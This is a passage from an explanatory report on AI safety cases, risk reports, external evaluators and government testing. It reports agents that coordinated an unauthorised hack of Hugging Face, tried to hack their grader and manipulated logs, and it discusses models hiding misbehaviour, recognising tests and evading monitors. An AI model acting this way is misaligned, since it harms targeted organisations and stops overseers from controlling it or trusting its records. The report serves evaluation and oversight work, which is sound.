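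In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained red-teaming on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But a proof about software doesn't stop attackers from tricking an employee or exploiting a badly configured system. ARIA excludes these routes from its call, along with compromised suppliers and physical leaks from hardware, and estimates that the remaining routes account for 30% to 40% of cyberattack costs. Attackers can also exploit faults below the level of the proof, such as those a compiler introduces into correct code or those in the chip itself.

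AI-written proofs help much less with claims about the model itself. Open problems in mathematics usually come with an exact statement to prove, but nobody has written one for "this model will not help a novice make a weapon", so a better prover would have nothing to prove. A prover also can't supply the facts that a world model needs, such as which proteins let a virus into a cell.

Even a simple specification can miss what people care about. The bank might specify that nobody can change or delete a log entry, and prove that the software meets this specification. The agent could still fill the disk with useless entries until the log stopped recording. The software would meet its specification, but the bank would have no record of what the agent did next. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help find gaps like this by criticising draft specifications and generating difficult cases. Someone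 still has to decide whether the corrected version captures what the bank wants. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and wants people to audit both carefully. If the bank let one AI system write the specification, the world model and the proof, it could receive a valid certificate for a claim that doesn't protect it.

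## How would the evidence be turned into a decision to release?

The bank now has thousands of clean test tasks, some results from a monitor and a proof about its log server. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies switching the agent on. Companies in several hazardous industries make that decision using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

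*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts, including an objective, arguments and evidence. The objective is the top claim. In the paper's sketch of a case for an imaginary model, the objective is that the chance of the system causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below one in 10 million a year. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims and explain why it follows from them. The evidence, such as test results and red-team reports, supports the smaller claims.

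The scope states the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspicious use to staff. The case also allows for some improvement after release, including a year of better prompts and tools. Once the improvement goes beyond that, the case no longer holds and the developer has to write a new one.

The case must show that the developer followed its own safety policy and explain why following that policy makes the system safe enough, including why the policy's thresholds are set at the right levels.

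### From nuclear plants to frontier models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In industries such as energy and petrochemicals, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that a company could follow the rules without thinking through everything that might go wrong. With a safety case, the company had to explain why its own design was safe. Buhl and colleagues found little direct evidence that safety cases work, though such evidence is hard to produce and most practitioners consider them effective.

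Buhl and colleagues proposed using safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, as did Clymer and colleagues. AISI made them a research topic the same year, and its researchers have since drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

Safety cases don't transfer easily to AI. Aircraft engineers build to a specification and can list the ways each part might fail, but developers discover much of what a frontier model can do only after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that many AI systems have no agreed right answers to test against. A case may then have to argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though they were never certified themselves. An update by the model's supplier can also invalidate the case. Lee and colleagues propose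 reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and software that updates a case as new test results arrive.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case before they build anything. They consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design, including but not limited to testing. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as whether to change a model's training to limit what it knows about weapons. The bank bought a finished model, so only its supplier could write that part of the case.

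### Three ways to argue that a system is safe

The simplest argument for release is that the system is unable to cause the harm. This argument relies on capability tests, the best-developed kind of evidence, and if it succeeds, nobody has to ask what the model intends or whether its filters work. But it weakens as models improve, and Anthropic can no longer use it for known biological weapons. The tests also become less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest risk report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to show much.

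A developer can instead argue that safeguards will prevent the harm the model is capable of causing. Red-teaming and proof can both support this argument, but the safeguards also have to keep working. The same post reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any safety case written during those months would have relied on protection that was partly missing.

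The remaining argument is that the model could cause the harm but can be trusted not to. This is the hardest argument to support, because serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in tests and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. It also tends to depend on an argument about what the model is unable to do. In its August report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. Several later claims depend on this one, because a record free of misbehaviour is weak evidence if the models could have hidden it. As models get better at concealment, the argument from inability fails, and so does the argument from trust. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the limitations of its assessment.

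### A safety case for the bank's agent

Suppose the bank wants the agent to pay invoices for 90 days. The top claim is that the agent's unauthorised payments will cost the bank less than $100,000 in that time. The case covers one version of the agent, with its current tools, doing at most 10,000 tasks a day. It lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the supplier changes the model or the bank adds a tool. The results in the table are invented.

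| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unauthorised payment less than once in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 realistic test tasks without an attempt |
| No payment above $1,000 goes out unless two employees approve it | A proof that the payment software enforces this rule |
| A monitor stops at least 92% of smaller unauthorised payments | The monitor caught 285 of 300 planted attempts, and the software holds every payment for an hour so that staff can cancel it |

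The monitor caught 95% of the planted attempts, and the 92% figure is lower to allow for chance in the sample. At 10,000 tasks a day, the agent makes at most 10 attempts a day, or 900 over the whole period. The monitor misses at most 8% of them, or 72. Each missed attempt costs the bank no more than $1,000, so the total loss is at most $72,000, and the case appears to succeed.

Two of the sub-claims could easily be wrong. If the agent recognised 90% of the tests, the limit on its attempts would be ten times higher and the loss could reach $720,000. If it disguises its payments better than the testers disguised theirs, and the monitor catches only half, the loss could reach $450,000. If both sub-claims are wrong, the loss could reach $4.5 million.

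The weakest part of the case is the argument that connects the evidence to the top claim. The calculation assumes that the agent makes only one unauthorised payment per task, but the agent could split $50,000 into fifty payments of $1,000. All three sub-claims could therefore be true while the top claim is false. A reviewer who checked each piece of evidence separately might miss this, which is a good reason to write the argument down.

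The bank could fix this by having the payment software cap unapproved payments at a total of $1,000 a day. The bank could then lose at most $90,000 from those payments over 90 days, even if every one were fraudulent and the monitor missed them all. This part of the case would no longer depend on trusting the agent. But employees would have to approve every other payment, and people facing a long queue of requests may stop reading them carefully. The bank should next test whether they do, by slipping false invoices into the queue and counting how many the employees approve.

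### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest published documents to a safety case for a frontier model. The first was a practice version. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also specified which future models the conclusion would cover, much as a safety case states its scope.

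The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers models in use by mid-July, including Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Mythos 5 and heavily used by staff. The section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims.

The bank's case differs from Anthropic's report in two ways. The bank's top claim is a sum of money, so a reviewer can calculate how wrong a sub-claim would have to be before the case fails. Anthropic's conclusions are ratings such as "low", which don't allow that calculation. The bank also makes its case before switching the agent on, whereas Anthropic's report assesses models that people were already using. Anthropic reviews models before internal use in a separate process.

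### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could examine the argument but not the underlying data, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

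METR saw extensive private data for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR and Anthropic disagree about an early warning threshold, which Anthropic describes as AI progress reaching twice its pace before AI sped up the work. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but METR thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

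The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number but didn't tell readers how close it was to the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a separate assessment of the company's progress by October, estimated a speed-up of about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to settle whether the pace has doubled.

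Outsiders can't easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows.

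Another problem is that METR's earlier reviews relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, which a developer can't use when deciding whether to release it. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of its staff. METR (2026) judged that the survey was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence, and found that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about the same model, METR agreed that the risk was very low but would have been less confident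 without several weeks of public use.

### Documents written to persuade

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case used only to rubber-stamp a decision. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

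In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions. But he also credits it with voluntarily disclosing alarming information. A company interested only in persuading readers would probably not have mentioned an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

One proposed remedy is a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This weakens the claim that other industries have shown the method to work, but the idea may still be useful, because a person paid to attack the bank's case would have a good chance of thinking of split payments.

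An outsider could also write the whole assessment. METR did this in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents operating out of control inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An outside assessor has no product to sell, but still depends on the companies for much of the evidence.

Leaving confidence unquantified is also a weakness. If a conclusion required eight independent claims to be true and each had a 90% chance, the conclusion would have only a 43% chance of meeting that requirement. A reader can't do this calculation with words like "unlikely". Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer state its confidence in each claim and in the top claim. These figures could be guesses that look more precise than they are. A developer that can't justify a probability could at least explain how wrong each sub-claim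 would have to be for the top claim to fail, as the bank can.

### Who has to prove what

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A law could instead allow a release unless a regulator shows that the system is too dangerous.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a law bans agents that break a certain rule more than once in 10,000 tasks, and the only evidence is 3,000 test tasks with no violations. Those results are consistent with a violation rate of nearly one in 1,000, so the developer can't show that its agent complies. With no violations on record, the regulator can't show that the agent exceeds the limit either. The agent therefore stays off the market if the burden is on the developer and goes on sale if it is on the regulator.

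The same applies to the dispute over Anthropic's threshold. METR's view that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold would be a serious obstacle if Anthropic had to show that they had not, but it would not be enough if METR had to show that they had.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold most of the evidence and decide how much more to collect. If a regulator has to prove danger, a developer can benefit from not looking for it. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A strict burden on developers could therefore keep such a system off the market even if it were safe. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by putting the burden on the developer only for models above a capability threshold, but they would have to decide who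 must prove whether a model is above it.

The burden of proof also has little force if nothing happens when a developer fails to meet it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that the company's current safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

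## When must outsiders look, and what access do they need?

The bank can finish its safety case before it switches the agent on, because until then the agent has no access to real money. A frontier developer has no such clear starting point, because its model runs code during training, takes tests on real computers and then works alongside the company's staff before anyone decides whether to release it.

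Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why a check on the final version is not enough. First, some of the worst outcomes could happen during internal deployment, for example if a misaligned model started running copies of itself inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. Second, many risks also depend on the people and procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Third, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

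Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff, so it stood to gain from its own conclusion. But METR had argued in January 2025, well over a year before any of the arrangements described below, that pre-deployment testing was an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

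Testing a model can miss even a large procedural failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one. Someone could have found that gap by checking where the filters were running, but not by testing the model with its filters on.

### Two incidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted several days. Roughly 700 agents coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

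An explainer website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, has data on 1,206 agents that had some involvement in the incident. In at least 20 of their transcripts, the agent considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a person.

The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Anthropic's chief executive treats it as a serious warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. This is one executive's forecast, and although the incident showed misalignment, it did not show that agents are capable of a takeover on that scale.

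The website's timeline of the agents' activity ends on 12 July. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days on site at OpenAI, and METR published their account on 26 August.

A final test would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It could still have revealed the same tendency in time to protect customers, but it might also have missed it. The bank's 3,000 test tasks each involve one agent working alone, and adding more such tasks would not show what several hundred agents do once they find a way to communicate.

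In the AI Security Institute incident described earlier, agents acted against real people and organisations during an evaluator's own test, and staff noticed only after the harm had begun. A rule that forbids release until a model has passed its tests would not have prevented either incident, because both happened during tests. Testing a model's hacking ability means giving a capable agent tools and a target, so someone should verify the containment before the test starts.

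Outsiders have begun to check this kind of protection directly. In the spring of 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Neither exercise was tied to a product launch.

### Why release still matters

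Before release, a model's users are mostly employees whom the company has vetted and can dismiss, but release adds many more people, including criminals. The hospital feared that a model would help an untrained stranger break in, and that danger mostly begins on release day. Testers also can't examine the safeguards that customers will face until the developer has built them.

Release can also be irreversible. A company that finds a fault in a model it runs on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the product, but once it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies. This is a reason to check a model more rigorously before publishing its weights than before opening a paid service.

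When to check depends on the claim. Evidence about whether a model misbehaves unprompted is needed before staff give it access to company systems, and evidence about its safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. The model's weights need protection as soon as they are worth stealing.

AISI suggests testing at intervals and again after certain events. These would include the changes after release mentioned earlier and a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training.

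Checking only at release also lets a developer that can't pass, or doesn't want to try, keep its strongest model in-house and use it to build the next one. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily while it was still unreleased. METR designed its early 2026 assessment of four companies around the companies rather than their products, so that it could repeat the assessment periodically whether or not anyone had released a model.

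### From the public interface to a desk in the office

An outsider with the least access uses the same interface as any customer and sees only the model's answers. This exposes no secrets, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators must understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks.

A company can instead give evaluators access to a model before release, with features that customers don't get. In METR's assessment, each company provided its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Outside reviewers also need enough time, and they have had from none to more than 20 working days before a release. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the policy research group IAPS, reports that evaluators such as Apollo and METR lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

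Evaluators can also read documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages left out of the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen written questions. This access lets a reviewer test an argument, although the company still writes every answer.

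Apollo Research (2026) argues that deeper access, to a model's weights and internal activity, is necessary because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless. The blind audit described earlier supports this, since the only team that failed to find the planted objective had neither the weights nor the training data.

An embedded evaluator has the most access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to employees. This helps most with questions an outsider wouldn't think to ask. An evaluator who reads that "monitors cover all coding agents" can test those monitors from outside, but an engineer at the next desk might mention a group of agents that nobody connected to the monitors.

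### Four levels of assurance

More access is useful only if it lets the evaluator take less on trust, for example when verifying a developer's promise to test every model before staff use it. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. For example, an auditor might examine one model's tests but accept the company's word about when staff started using it. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

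The second level requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The auditor might compare the dates in the test logs with the dates when staff gained access, and ask engineers whether any model had skipped the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

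At the third level, auditors would assume still less and examine the company's systems and processes more fully. For example, they might collect logs from the company's machines themselves instead of accepting copies. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, which would require establishing that nobody had altered the logs or run an undeclared model elsewhere. Neither level was technically or organisationally feasible when the paper came out, and its recommendations include funding research and early pilots to change that.

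Even a conclusion reached with a high level of assurance may also become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. They would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings continuously.

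### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Both companies also joined a White House accord on working with outside evaluators. The agreements that followed differ widely.

Anthropic started with METR, announcing the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

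OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two at OpenAI whose terms are clearest.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | METR publishes its assessments, with no company veto |
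| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which can explain how redactions limit the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | One report under Transluce's editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models |

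Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of its agreement. Under the same agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could ask to see the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

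Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, faces a more serious restriction. Its staff will see at least one internal-only model, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they can't publish results about it. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about unreleased models, even though internal use is a main reason for embedding evaluators. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

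METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the monitors. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

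This did not satisfy critics who had expected Altman to keep his promise in full. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

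METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to the second level of Brundage and colleagues' scale, because METR can examine how the company works as well as what one model does. Transluce's pilot is nearer the first level. An evaluator could not rule out deception by a company determined to hide something in either case.

### Access and evidence

An evaluator can see everything and still run a bad test, a common objection that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states in its title. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly stresses expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Even complete records may be unreliable if agents can change them. The Hugging Face website lists manipulating logs among the agents' activities. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems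 have started to cover up misbehaviour.

Another difficulty is that readers see only what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but its redactions to METR's October assessment left readers with an estimate they couldn't check.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" companies' claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy practices that work, independent scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could judge how good the evaluator was. Cotra, who was writing in a personal capacity, concedes that the Hugging Face report fell short of this because it described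 the investigators' methods but left out their prompts and code.

Apollo Research sees more value in publishing only a conclusion. An independent evaluator can review internal details too sensitive to release and report just whether the developer's claim is true. That may be the only option where the evidence would help an attacker or a competitor. But the reader has to trust the evaluator's judgement, and few evaluators have a long enough record to justify that trust. Cotra's approach is better when a company can follow it without exposing its secrets, particularly while there is no agreement on what makes a good test.

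### Independence from the company

Anthropic wrote in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The critic SE Gyges doesn't think METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

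These ties are a reason for caution, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, and has found gaps in the company's monitoring. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisor over an unwelcome report. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and such a law could also make the access harder to withdraw.

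Money creates similar problems. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI, will evaluate Anthropic's models through its specialist business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That money could train many evaluators, but a firm with that much invested in a partnership may hesitate to publish findings that would end it. According to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

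Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when moving between audit work and industry. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and waiting periods. An evaluator who relies on the company for renewed access would still have a reason to soften criticism of it.

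### Scarce staff and shared secrets

Anthropic's METR team and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six people each. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment is a relatively new field and thinks it can complement companies' internal safety work but not replace it. Apollo agrees that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) takes different skills from building models. One team of specialists could therefore work across several developers, if outside assessments become normal and don't depend on one cooperative company.

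AI could do some of the reading. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review its August risk report and, as The Next Web reports, gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. OpenAI's human assessors, by contrast, have no access to Slack. But a model reviewing its own developer is not independent, and a flaw in the model could affect the review.

Each additional evaluator also creates another way information could leak. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

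Keeping evaluators on site and on company equipment reduces this risk, because the sensitive material never leaves the building. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the team, or having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. These measures protect the company but can weaken the check. A company that supplies an evaluator's laptop could see which files the evaluator opens, and a summary can leave out important details.

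Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a developer sees the questions and trains its next model on them, a good score no longer shows much about the model's ability or behaviour, and the evaluator has to write a new test.

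## Which government testing regimes exist, and what do they check?

METR works inside Anthropic, and Apollo inside OpenAI, because the companies invited them. Governments could require access, but in late 2026 few do so before a frontier model is released. American and British officials test models that developers choose to hand over. California and the European Union require developers to assess their own models and account for the results. China, unlike the other four, requires a service to pass a test with published pass marks before the public can use it.

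### The American testing centre

The US government's testing centre started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

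NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It examines foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour, but its remit doesn't mention checking American models for covert behaviour. The centre is also responsible for guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad, which gives it a role in defending the industry whose risks it measures.

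On 5 May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

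This work mainly addresses the claim about dangerous capabilities, and provides little evidence on whether the filters on the bank's version would hold. The centre can suggest improvements but can't stop a release, and the public sees little of what it finds in American models. The assessments NIST has announced in 2026 include those of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

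### The June order and its 30 days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, and the US government began to look for a more formal process. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

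Under the order, these 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners". That may be much earlier than the public release, although commentators often describe them as the 30 days before release. Suppose a developer plans to give the model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could start on 2 August and end when the partners get the model. The developer could then change the model for two months before the bank could buy it, and the order doesn't provide for a second look.

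Thirty days is enough for most existing tests, but too short for a study like the Boston laboratory trial and far too short for inventing a method. The order also covers only hacking, so even if the NSA measured that perfectly, the bank would learn nothing about whether its agent tends to misbehave or whether anyone could steal the weights.

The main objection to the NSA's role is that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process could catch a technical error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, though adding them would lengthen the process. The paper also recommends that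 NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. At present, a bank that applied for early access could not know whether it qualified.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats this as a shortcoming, because a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is what a mandatory regime would need. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the administration had little choice, because the order cites no law that would support compulsory approval and courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without one.

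### How export controls removed two models

The government has also restricted models in another way. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

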